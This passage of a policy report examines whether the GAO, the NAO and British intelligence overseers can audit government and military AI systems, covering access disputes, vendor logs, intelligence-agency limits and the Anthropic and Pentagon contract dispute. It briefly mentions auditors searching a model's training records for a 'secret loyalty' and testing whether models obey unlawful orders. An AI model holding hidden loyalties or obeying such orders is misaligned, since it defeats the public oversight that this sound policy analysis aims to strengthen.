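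The dispute should ease when the president's opponents control Congress, because they can then make requests as committee chairs. They can also issue subpoenas, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has already urged Congress to do. NOAA's argument is most harmful when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because the members most likely to ask for an awkward audit are then ranking members.

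### How common refusals are

The DOGE audits are unusual for the GAO. In June its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told the news site NOTUS that the office was getting what it needed for most of its work. In August its spokeswoman said, "The vast majority of agencies continue to cooperate with GAO," in NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

She had been less positive with her own staff at a meeting in May, where she described "some outright denials" and officials named five especially uncooperative bodies, including the White House budget office, which has been openly hostile to the GAO. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* also reports that the GAO does not count how many of its audits run into access problems, so it is impossible to tell what share of audits refusals affect.

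The problem predates this administration. In 2024 the GAO complained that President Biden's Department of Education had "regularly delayed" information, and members of Congress had to intervene. The GAO began another audit that year, on a senator's blockade of military promotions, and none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders it approached would talk to it.

Auditors can still use records that arrive late, but a refusal can leave them with only public information. The GAO eventually got what it needed from Biden's Education Department, and showed how errors had led to 432,000 fewer people applying for student aid. In a 2025 study of the CFPB, auditors had to rely on publicly available court filings, official notices and press releases. The current difficulties had begun by April 2025, when the then Comptroller General told senators that the budget office and the EPA were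 not cooperating while his staff pursued 39 inquiries into frozen funding (Tully-McManus 2025, *GAO*).

Good cooperation on most subjects is also only partly reassuring for a monitor of power concentration. An agency loses little by showing auditors how it buys software, but it has more to lose when they ask who can direct a project the president cares about. The DOGE audits suggest that cooperation is least reliable on questions of that kind.

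The GAO has mostly responded by negotiating. Its leaders told staff to consider narrowing their requests when an agency is reluctant, to keep track of deadlines, and to involve supervisors or members of Congress if the agency still does not answer. This often makes sense for an office that will need the same officials' help next year. But narrowing a request lets a reluctant agency influence what the auditors examine. If the AI system changes quickly, its logs may also disappear during a year of negotiation.

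Under the formal procedure, an agency head who received a section 716 letter would have to explain a refusal in writing. The president or budget director could then block a lawsuit only by certifying that the records qualify for withholding. In DOGE's case, the budget director, Russell Vought, might have a stake in that decision, because the GAO lists him among the four people who led DOGE's work from the president's office. Congress could fix this by letting only the president certify records about the budget director's own activities.

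### The British right of access

Section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller and Auditor General a simpler right of access. For a value-for-money examination, the NAO may see any document it reasonably requires, at all reasonable times, and may require explanations from the people who hold it. The section sets no timetable and does not let ministers block a request by issuing a certificate.

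An argument like NOAA's would have no basis in Britain, where the Comptroller and Auditor General decides what to examine. It makes no legal difference whether a government MP, an opposition MP or nobody in Parliament suggested the topic.

The Act contains no special procedure for settling disputes. The NAO could apply for judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a public body's decision in court. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, a looser test than the injury Bates required, so the NAO would probably not lose for lack of standing, as Walker did. A lawsuit would still be slow and embarrassing for both sides.

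The NAO's more practical means of getting records is the Public Accounts Committee. The senior official in each department is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. An official who kept a document from the auditors could expect the committee to ask why in public, with an NAO report before it. Financial audits add some pressure, because auditors who cannot get enough evidence about the accounts may have to qualify their opinion on them.

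These pressures work best when officials care about the committee's opinion. A minister with a large majority might accept a bad hearing to keep an AI project hidden. The GAO at least has a statute that sets out the steps for bringing a dispute before a judge, but American agencies have ignored requests for a year or more without the dispute reaching even the first step.

### Records that contractors and AI vendors hold

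A company may hold the most useful evidence about a government AI system, including logs of what officials asked the system to do. The GAO can subpoena people and companies outside the government, and go to court if they refuse. But section 716 allows a subpoena only for a record that the GAO already has a right to see, either under another law or because the holder agreed.

Most large federal contracts include a clause that lets the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, examine records that directly relate to the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court read this kind of clause narrowly. It ruled that the GAO could see records of what it cost to make the drugs the government had bought, but not most records of the drug companies' research and marketing.

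An AI company could make a similar argument. Logs of a police force's use of a model relate directly to the contract, but records of how the company trained the model for all its customers may not. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would need those training records. The GAO's access to them would depend on the wording of the contract and on how a court applied a case about medicines to software.

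The standard clause for commercial purchases has also long exempted contractors from creating or keeping any record that they would not keep in the ordinary course of business or because a law requires it. If the contract also forbids a contractor to retain data, the contractor could comply fully with a subpoena and have nothing to hand over.

The GAO's access to records is even less certain under the military's special agreements with AI companies, which avoid the normal purchasing rules. The law generally requires prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to include a clause giving the GAO access. It allows exceptions, including for some companies that rarely accept government audits, and a senior official can waive the requirement.

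The British Act gives the NAO access to documents in the custody or "under the control" of the body it is examining. If a department has a contractual right to retrieve its logs from a company's servers, it arguably controls them. If the contract leaves control with the company, the NAO may need a separate right of access, which government contracts commonly provide through an audit clause that names the Comptroller and Auditor General. A department that agrees to a contract without such a clause could limit the NAO's access to the logs.

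Both governments could deal with much of this when they buy a system. The contract could require the vendor or the agency to log instructions and changes, keep the logs for a fixed number of years and show them to the national auditor on request. It could also cover test results and relevant training records. For existing systems, Congress could amend section 716 to let the GAO subpoena any record about a company's supply of AI to a coercive agency, regardless of the contract's terms. The vendor would then have its own legal duty, so an agency head who ignored the GAO's letters could no longer withhold the logs by leaving them with the company.

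## What a legislative body can see of military and intelligence AI

Auditors can use a contract clause to obtain an AI system's logs only if they know the system exists. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep many of their systems secret, and those systems could concentrate power faster than most others. A leader who wanted to find opponents, eavesdrop on them and send troops against them would need these agencies. The public AI use case inventories leave out much of the agencies' work, so an outside monitor has no list to start from.

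Military use of AI is growing quickly. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) gives the Defense Department's own figures for GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models. About 80,000 people used it in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Some of this use is clerical, such as drafting personnel evaluations and award citations. But on 1 May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more tools on its classified networks.

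Maven, which the GAO examined as a purchase, has spread too. By September all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, used it to analyse intelligence and operational data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The department's AI chief said it had replaced as many as ten older systems. Whoever controls Maven therefore controls more than before, but a monitor would have fewer systems to examine.

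### What intelligence agencies may withhold from the GAO

The GAO cannot sue for foreign intelligence records, but in 2010 Congress gave it a weaker way to get them. The law (50 U.S.C. § 3308, available on FindLaw) requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to write a directive on what the GAO's head, the Comptroller General, may see. The director must consult the Comptroller General but decides the wording and can amend it at any time. Amendments go to Congress with the Comptroller General's comments and normally take effect 60 days later.

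The director issued Intelligence Community Directive 114, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), the following year. It promises cooperation "to the fullest extent possible" and then sets limits:

- Agencies should generally give cleared auditors finished intelligence reports and information about running government-wide programmes.
- When the GAO audits "core" intelligence activities, agencies should generally withhold anything within the remit of the congressional intelligence committees. The core covers collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and funding.
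- Agencies must not provide information about intelligence sources and methods or about covert action.
- Agencies may not refuse the GAO categorically, or solely because the national intelligence budget pays for a programme.

An agency should look for another way to meet a GAO request before refusing it, and must justify any refusal to the GAO in writing. But the head of each agency makes the decision, and the directive gives the GAO no way to appeal outside the agency.

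These rules predate today's AI and are poorly suited to monitoring it. A system that ranks people for investigation is an analytical technique in the ordinary sense, and an agency could describe the system's instructions as a method. The agency could then follow the directive faithfully without showing the GAO anything about how the system chooses people. It would have a weaker case for withholding how many analysts the system had replaced or which officials had to approve its results.

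Before the directive took effect, Gene Dodaro, then the Comptroller General, wrote to the director that agencies had previously refused requests on "a very expansive view" of what intelligence covers. He warned that they might read the word "core" just as broadly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* quotes the letter. Dodaro still welcomed the directive on the whole, because it presumed cooperation and required timely answers. Kel McClanahan, a national security lawyer, was still treating the directive's 2011 wording as the current rule in 2022.

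A Defense Department instruction of January 2009 recognises that the Comptroller General may be unable to compel access to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but adds that officials should not deny it "categorically". They must consider each refusal carefully and have a legitimate reason for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* (2009) notes that military intelligence agencies had historically been more forthcoming than the CIA, which generally refused to cooperate with the auditors. Under Directive 114, departmental rules like this one take priority, except for national intelligence that the national intelligence budget helps to fund.

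The GAO's ordinary right to records covers military AI unrelated to intelligence, including classified weapons if the auditors have the necessary clearances. A monitor could therefore expect to see more of a military's AI than of an intelligence agency's.

### Whether only the intelligence committees may oversee intelligence

The law requires the president and the agencies to inform Congress about intelligence activities through the House and Senate intelligence committees. For decades the executive has argued that this arrangement excludes the GAO. McClanahan (2022), in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, traces the argument to a 1988 Justice Department opinion. The opinion came after the GAO tried to find out whether American foreign policy took enough account of crimes by senior foreign officials.

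The Justice Department gave two reasons for refusing. It argued that foreign policy was the president's constitutional responsibility, so the GAO's power to evaluate programmes carried out under existing law did not cover it. It also argued that when Congress set up a system for informing the intelligence committees, it made that system its only way to obtain secret intelligence.

A president could extend the first reason to military AI by arguing that commanding troops is also a constitutional responsibility. The reason would be less convincing for military AI, because the armed forces buy and run AI systems with money Congress appropriates and under laws it passes.

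The second reason came up again in 2010, when the White House threatened to veto a bill that would have confirmed the GAO's authority over the intelligence agencies. Dodaro replied that neither the wording of the oversight law nor its legislative history made the committees' role exclusive. He added that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded" the GAO's work for the intelligence committees themselves and put at risk its work for other committees, including Armed Services and Judiciary. Congress settled for the directive instead of confirming the GAO's authority in law.

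The agencies also have a practical interest in keeping secrets to as few people as possible. But section 3308 holds GAO staff to the same confidentiality rules and penalties as the agency's own staff. The GAO also has people who could do the work. About 1,000 of its analysts had top secret clearances in 2008, and 73 had clearance for intelligence information. McClanahan testified that by 2022 the GAO had more employees cleared for the most sensitive intelligence than the two committees had staff.

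A request from an intelligence committee does not guarantee the GAO full access either. Dodaro told Congress in 2019 that the GAO had more difficulty when other committees made the request. But an internal CIA regulation, which McClanahan attached to his testimony, keeps core information from the GAO even when an intelligence committee has assigned the work. The CIA sends that information straight to the committee instead, so members receive it without the GAO's analysis.

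Under the directive, the GAO can still examine how intelligence agencies are managed. McClanahan, who campaigns for a larger GAO role, therefore overstates the directive's effect in concluding that it leaves the GAO able to investigate "basically nothing". In 2018 Dodaro described recent GAO work on the agencies' facilities and contracts, and Maven's imagery programme belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is itself an intelligence agency. A monitor of power concentration, however, would ask about the work that the agencies treat as core.

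Dodaro had the better legal argument, but the agencies have won in practice because the GAO cannot take them to court. Congress could change this by rewriting section 3308 so that the director no longer decides what counts as core. Congress might, for example, bar agencies from refusing to tell cleared auditors what an AI system logs, who can instruct it or which human approvals it has replaced. Agencies could still protect the names of their informants and the targets of their operations.

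### What the GAO has reported about military AI

A 2022 GAO report covered the Defense Department's AI strategies and its attempt to compile an internal inventory. It was the public version of a fuller report and omitted material the department considered sensitive. The department later adopted a new AI strategy in response to one of the recommendations.

GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases went into more detail about particular systems. Officials admitted that the department had first paid for Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, because it wanted the new capability as fast as possible. They later found that they could not hold the suppliers accountable for what they delivered. Missing requirements affect control as well as cost, because an auditor has little to compare a targeting system's present uses with if nobody wrote down what it was supposed to do.

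The same audit covered Cyclops, which is meant to improve targeting for a new Army combat vehicle. Some suppliers had quoted licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army rejected that price. So the GAO could publish a fairly frank account of what a weapon's AI would cost. The GAO looked less closely at the $200 million agreements with leading AI companies, including Anthropic.

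Another GAO report, published in October 2026, came closer to monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials acknowledged that the department's AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines on responsible AI. In 2022 the department chose an office to oversee responsible use. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

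The staffing figure shows how an outside auditor can inform Congress without revealing a secret. Congress might have assumed that the department had a working internal check on its AI, but it learned that the check was seven people short. The finding about guidelines is a weaker basis for monitoring because the department wrote the guidelines and can change them. NPR also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI.

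### What the Anthropic dispute brought into the open

In 2026 the public learned a good deal about one company's military contracts because the company and the Defense Department fell out. Anthropic makes Claude, which the department began using in connection with military operations in 2024. That date is on record because three judges included it in an order of 8 April, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. (The department now calls itself the Department of War.)

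The contract terms became public in a later opinion from the same court, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

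Hegseth then designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic argued that the department contradicted itself by demanding up to six more months of Claude while banning other contractors from using the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The long deadline suggests that the armed forces could not easily do without Claude, which the public could not have learned from any inventory.

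Even Anthropic did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March, according to its brief, Anthropic (2026).

The courts have disagreed about the department's conduct. A federal judge in California found over the summer that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

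The public learned little from this about what the military did with Claude. The press reported its use in the raid on Venezuela's leader and in the conflict with Iran, but neither court had to decide whether those uses were proper. The appeals court considered whether Hegseth could reasonably distrust the supplier. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority saw the model's unpredictability as a reason to defer to the department, though a monitor could have seen it as a reason to examine the logs.

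No monitor appears to have revealed any of the main facts. The public learned of the contract terms, the January instruction and the deadline through the company and the courts. The GAO's April report mentioned the 2025 agreements but did not describe the disputed limits on use. None of CAISI's tasks would have led it to report on them.

Litigation is also an unreliable way to learn what a supplier's contract allows. Anthropic could sue because it had refused a term, lost business and could afford lawyers. A company that accepts "any lawful use" has no reason to disclose its terms in court. The public therefore knows most about Anthropic, and much less about the companies that have since put their models on classified networks.

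An auditor with access to the contracts could have told Congress in 2025 which suppliers prohibited mass surveillance, without needing intelligence sources or operational details. O'Keefe's proposed approval requirement would go further by imposing civil and criminal penalties on officials who knowingly used an unapproved system and suppliers who knowingly helped them. Running a secret system would then be a legal risk even before an auditor found it.

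### Who watches British intelligence

Britain divides oversight of military and intelligence AI among an audit office, a committee of parliamentarians and a judge. The table shows what each can see and what limits its access.

| Body | What it can see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office (NAO) | The intelligence agencies' accounts and spending records, and the Ministry of Defence's programmes | It cannot question the merits of policy, and secrecy restricts what it publishes |
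| Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) | The spending, administration and policy of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, some of their operations, and some intelligence work in other departments | Ministers can withhold sensitive information, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | How agencies and police forces use powers such as interception, hacking and bulk collection of data | The commissioner's job is tied to those powers, and the prime minister can keep passages out of the published annual report |

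The NAO audits the accounts of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies. The government publishes only a combined financial statement for the three, so a reader cannot tell how much any of them spends on AI. The NAO has occasionally published more, as in its 2003 report on GCHQ's new headquarters, which covered the steep rise in the cost of moving the agency's computers. That report shows that auditors can publicly criticise a secret agency's project, but it too was about spending.

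The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House votes on its own members. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can normally examine an operation only when it is over and of significant national interest, unless the prime minister asks it to or the agencies volunteer the information. An AI system that runs continuously may never count as over. The committee could still examine the policy for using the system, its cost and the staff it replaced. In 2025 the chair, Lord Beamish, complained that the committee's staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees.

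The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, has the strongest access. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires officials to hand over whatever the commissioner needs for the job, so the commissioner can look at an AI tool that searches intercepted messages. Judges working with the commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, and a panel of technical experts advises on new technology. A 2024 amendment lets agencies use datasets under lighter controls if people have little or no expectation of privacy in the data. The agencies wanted this change partly to train machine-learning models.

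Suppose MI5 began using AI to decide which suspects its officers should investigate first, based on data it already held lawfully. The National Audit Office could see what the tool cost, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner could check whether officers had searched the data lawfully, and the Intelligence and Security Committee could ask ministers about the policy. Any of the three might ask who could change the tool's instructions, but none has a statutory duty to, and each could reasonably assume that another had asked.

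Oversight covers military AI less than intelligence AI. The ISC covers Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence staff, but not the AI in a weapon or a command post. Such systems often use no investigatory power, which leaves the commissioner nothing to review. The NAO has its usual right to the ministry's records. Parliament's other committees mostly work from published and volunteered evidence, as a House of Lords committee did for its 2023 report on AI in weapon systems. Parliament could close much of the gap by having one of the three bodies list AI systems across the agencies and the armed forces. A secret list would naturally go to the ISC, but the ISC would need more staff to check it.

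### Seeing more and publishing less

An executive AI institute might avoid many of these obstacles. Its cleared engineers could test a secret system as colleagues of the people who run it, without a dispute over which branch they belonged to. Neither CAISI nor AISI has this task today, and the American early-access order puts its classified testing under the NSA.

Insiders such as the Pentagon's inspector general can see much that the public cannot. In August 2023, that office completed an evaluation of how the military's intelligence agencies use human language technology, software that processes speech and text. This is close to the core work that Directive 114 lets agencies keep from the GAO. The whole report is classified, but a 2026 memorandum from the DoW Office of Inspector General lists its title among evaluations with recommendations still open. Outsiders can therefore tell that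 the evaluation found problems and that the department had not finished fixing them three years later.

The GAO also has to leave secrets out of its public reports, but when a committee asks it for a classified audit, cleared members can read the full findings. Those members belong to a different branch of government from the officials who run the system. An institute's classified findings go first to its own minister or secretary, who may be the person criticised in them. Congress could require the institute to send the findings to the intelligence committees too, but Congress would then depend on a director whom the president can dismiss.

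Both kinds of monitor could show whether their access was working without publishing secrets. Directive 114 already requires each intelligence agency to have a process for documenting its formal refusals of GAO requests. Congress could require the agencies to publish the number of refusals every year, with a separate count for requests about AI. Members could use high numbers to decide where to start asking questions. A very low number might only mean that the auditors had stopped asking, so the GAO should publish how many requests it made.

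## Whether legislative bodies have the technical skill

Access to an AI system's logs is only useful to an auditor who can make sense of them. Monitoring government AI takes three skills, and a body can be good at one of them and have little of the others:

- Testing a model means finding out what it can do, and whether it will obey an order it should refuse.
- Examining a deployed system means studying the model together with one agency's data, settings, users and logs.
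- Judging the effect on power means working out whether the people who could once stop or refuse an action still can.

Testing a model takes a lot of work. IFP, a think tank, explains that a model's results increasingly depend on the software around it, so testers have to try different set-ups to find out what it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it failed because the question was faulty, or succeeded only by trying every possible answer.

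A good laboratory result may be a poor guide to how an agency uses the model. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) gives the example of facial recognition, where developers often report how well their systems work when the software accepts only matches it scores at 95% or higher, but some police forces may accept matches at 80%. The lower setting makes the software more likely to pick out the wrong person. Laboratory testers would not know which setting a police force had chosen, but an auditor could look it up in the force's system.

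### Which bodies have which skills

The executive institutes are the strongest at testing models, which is their main job. They have less experience with deployed government systems. According to IFP, nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

Audit offices know more about deployed systems. The GAO's auditors used sign-in logs and access requests to work out what DOGE staff could do in systems at two agencies. But those systems were databases and payment software, and the logs of an AI agent that plans its own work would be harder to interpret. POST's advisers can explain how a technology works, but they don't test models or inspect departments.

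None of these bodies regularly judges how AI affects checks on power, though OTA came close in the 1980s with its two surveillance studies. Such judgments require more skill in law and public administration than in computing, so a shortage of engineers is not the main obstacle. The GAO already has lawyers who advise Congress on whether agencies' spending is legal. They gave that kind of help 218 times in fiscal 2025, the GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). An audit team would need people like them alongside its engineers.

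### Staff, money and pay

The table uses the latest figures for each body, so the years differ slightly.

| Body | Budget | Technical staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | $860 million requested from Congress for fiscal 2027 | 175 projected for its science team in 2025 | About $233,000 budgeted per post, across all staff |
| NAO | £110 million net cost in 2025-26 | Included in a total of 1,101 staff | Median of £63,475, across all staff |
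| CAISI | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Enough money for about 40 | Normal federal scale stops at about $195,000 |
| AISI | £66 million a year | More than 100 | Most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 |

The GAO's pay figure is its staff budget divided by its number of posts. The estimate of 40 for CAISI is its budget divided by $350,000, IFP's expected cost per technical employee, including overheads. POST is much smaller than any of these bodies.

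The GAO's science team grew from 49 people in 2019 and had 42 staff with doctorates, in subjects such as microbiology and aerospace engineering. It also employs data scientists and cloud engineers, according to GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*. It is a general science team, so only some of its members could examine an AI system. Its technology assessments are also broad. Brown lists 44 that the team has published or begun since 2019, on subjects from wind energy to vaccines. Only two have titles that mention law enforcement, and both are about forensic algorithms, such as software that compares fingerprints or faces.

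The projection of 175 is also out of date because it came before the GAO lost almost 200 employees after last year's funding fights. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that the losses hit the office's information technology group hard, which slows the upgrades and new AI tools that auditors would use. The 2027 request would pay for 3,210 posts in all, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. The request has no separate line for the science team, so Congress cannot tell from it how many of the lost posts were technical.

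CAISI is short of money too. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a group of House members, puts its last appropriation at $10 million. IFP reaches $15 million by adding part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while shrinking NIST's laboratories as a whole, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year for its existing tasks, not counting any work on monitoring.

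AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing and sees leading models before their release. The audit offices have nothing similar, though the GAO has a secure space for trying out new tools and the NAO is setting up secure AI platforms this year. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the NAO costs in a year.

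An audit office would not need as much computing power as AISI, because it would examine a few government systems rather than every new model. In IFP's budget for CAISI, computing costs only 8% as much as staff and overheads. IFP estimates a cost of $350,000 per person, so a team of 20 AI engineers would cost about $7 million a year, less than 1% of the funding the GAO has requested.

Hiring the engineers may be harder than paying for them. About two-thirds of the NAO's staff are accountants or trainee accountants, and half its staff earn less than the bottom of AISI's usual pay range. The NAO must also by law consider keeping its employment terms broadly in line with the civil service's. But AISI is part of the civil service and adds a technical allowance to its engineers' basic salary, so the NAO could reasonably do the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical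 people even though companies pay more. An audit office might also attract people who want to investigate governments, though neither office has tried this on a large scale.

### What the August 2026 strategies promise

Both audit offices published an AI strategy in August 2026. Each strategy covers using AI to carry out audits and auditing the AI that agencies use, two activities that are easy to confuse.

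GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) is almost entirely about the office's own use of AI. It commits GAO to test new tools in pilots before adopting them widely, keep a public list of its AI uses and track the cost of each. Staff must review anything an AI system writes before it informs an audit, check it against sources and disclose that they used AI. The strategy's ratings of "foundational" or "developing" describe how well GAO runs its own AI, and GAO could be better or worse than that at auditing AI run by others.

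The GAO's strategy covers auditing agencies' AI mainly in the part about staff. The office plans to train its staff in the latest methods for these audits, including how to assess the financial, security and safety effects of an agency's AI. A network of staff interested in AI, formed in 2023, has working groups that cooperate on such audits. The strategy sets no target number or deadline for AI audits.

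The British strategy is more useful to a monitor, because NAO (2026) gives the audit of AI its own timetable:

- The office began building methods and skills in 2025.
- In 2026–27 it will complete a small number of case studies, while a working group decides what auditors need to learn.
- In 2027–29 it will apply consistent methods in its priority audits and get a better view of where government uses AI.
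- In 2030–35 auditing AI-enabled services and decisions will be an ordinary part of its work.

Britain will have had another general election by the time the last stage starts, and departments may have replaced many of the staff whose approval a monitor would want to record. In the early case studies, auditors will focus on financial management and service delivery, and examine value, quality and fairness. With those priorities, they would not start with the police or the intelligence agencies. However, the NAO plans to begin talks with Parliament in 2027–28 about what AI means for its remit, and MPs could use those talks to ask for audits of who controls coercive systems.

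The NAO's plans for its own use of AI are more ordinary. It will give all staff basic training, roll out Microsoft's Copilot and try AI in selected parts of its work. This will probably help a little with auditing government AI, since an auditor who has seen a chatbot cite a source that doesn't exist is likely to ask better questions about a department's chatbot.

### Audits of algorithms so far

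Auditors in other countries have already examined government algorithms in some detail. The best-known example is *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch equivalent of the NAO. The court chose nine algorithms that affected citizens or businesses, some simple and some complex. One helped award housing benefit, another helped send out traffic fines, and a third, the police's Crime Anticipation System, predicted where and when crime was likely.

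The Dutch auditors had published their criteria the year before. The criteria covered who was accountable for the algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, and ordinary IT controls, such as limits on who could open or change the system. Each of these areas included ethical questions. The auditors studied documents on each algorithm, interviewed the people responsible for it and compared what they found with the criteria.

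Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems that included poor control over their performance and effects, a risk of bias, and weak protection against leaks and unauthorised access. The police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias.

This is good evidence that an audit office can examine a system the police use, and a monitor of power would also ask who could change an algorithm. But the auditors were checking for minimum safeguards. They did not, for example, test whether a system would obey an unlawful order. That test would have made little sense for the algorithms of 2022, but it matters for AI agents that act on instructions.

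Later audits have covered more systems in less depth. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems, only about 5% of which appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements partly effective. About three-quarters of the AI models the tax office was using had no completed assessment of data ethics. Auditors do not need to read code to find that assessments are missing, but they cannot tell from this whether the models treat taxpayers fairly.

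Auditors also have a shared method for going further. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published *Auditing machine learning algorithms* in 2020 and have updated it since. It covers how a project is managed, its data, how developers built and tested the model, and how the agency runs it day to day. For each stage, it suggests whom to interview, what to ask for and which risks to look for. One risk is that an agency relies so heavily on consultants that none of its own staff understand the model. Auditors can do much of this work from documents, but to rerun a model they need its code and data, and someone who can work with both. The National Audit Office reports that the same five offices and Brazil's published a guide to auditing AI in December 2025.

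The NAO therefore helped write the method well before it planned to use it routinely. It has since become better at analysing data, and used advanced techniques in 26% of its value-for-money studies in 2025-26.

### Borrowing experts

Supporters of a legislative monitor often reply that it can hire outside experts for the skills it lacks. Audit offices already do this. Until recently, the NAO paid private firms to carry out about 100 audits a year, roughly a quarter of its work by volume. But in December 2023 its board decided to cut the contracted work by a third because the firms had become more expensive. NAO managers also have to spend time checking the quality of contracted audits. The office will still hire outside specialists where keeping the skill in-house would cost too much.

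A contractor could test one unusual system, but relying on contractors makes less sense for work a monitor has to do every year, because each firm leaves with much of what it has learned. Firms that know government AI well may also be selling advice on it to the departments being examined, so the audit office would need to see their client lists.

Secondments, in which another employer lends staff, are cheaper. The NAO had only one person on loan to it in 2025-26, so it has little recent experience of borrowing staff on the scale an AI team would need. It lends its own staff, who could help explain an audit of AI, to about ten parliamentary committees a year.

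Borrowing can compromise a monitor, as the executive's way of filling gaps shows. IFP suggests that CAISI could take staff on loan from other agencies, which would keep paying them, or sell its testing services to those agencies. These arrangements would be sensible for a centre that evaluates Chinese models. But if the centre monitored American agencies, a Pentagon engineer might examine the Pentagon's AI before going back to work there, and an agency that disliked its test results could stop buying the tests. IFP considers these arrangements stopgaps.

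Using an executive institute's laboratory raises a similar problem. AISI could run tests for the NAO that the NAO could not run alone, and if the tests were on a hospital booking system, there would be little reason to doubt the results. But if the prime minister cared about the system being tested, ministers might not need to change a result to interfere, because they could give the NAO's request a low priority.

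AI companies are another source of pressure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI's early access to models, which depends on the companies' goodwill, is under threat. An institute that wants to keep such access has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company over models it has already released.

CAISI has another conflict of interest. According to IFP, CAISI's technology fund loan was partly meant to help agencies adopt AI securely and effectively. If CAISI advised an agency on a system and later tested that system, it would be evaluating its own advice.

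Auditors sometimes depend on analysis by the body they are auditing. For its audit of DOGE at the Treasury, the GAO used the payments bureau's own forensic analysis of an employee's laptop. This can be reasonable when auditors have other evidence to compare it with, as the GAO did. An office without forensic specialists would find it harder to spot a mistake in such an analysis. The office O'Keefe proposes for Congress would have the same difficulty, because it would rely heavily on evaluations by others.

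An audit office can borrow technical help more safely if it keeps control of the work. Its own staff should choose the tests, receive the raw results, repeat some of the tests, and be able to publish findings that the lender dislikes. This requires a permanent team of engineers, though probably a small one.

It is safer for auditors to borrow AISI's tools than its staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation software. Auditors who ran it on their own computers would benefit from AISI's skill without needing a minister's cooperation for each test.

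### Whether AI can read the logs

A government AI system may produce more log entries in a month than an audit team could read in years. AI tools can now do much of the first reading, which makes a small team more realistic than it was two years ago. Audit offices have seen modest savings from simpler software. The NAO hired five fewer people than it had planned after introducing a tool that speeds up document checks. The GAO is studying whether AI can find patterns in data that people have missed.

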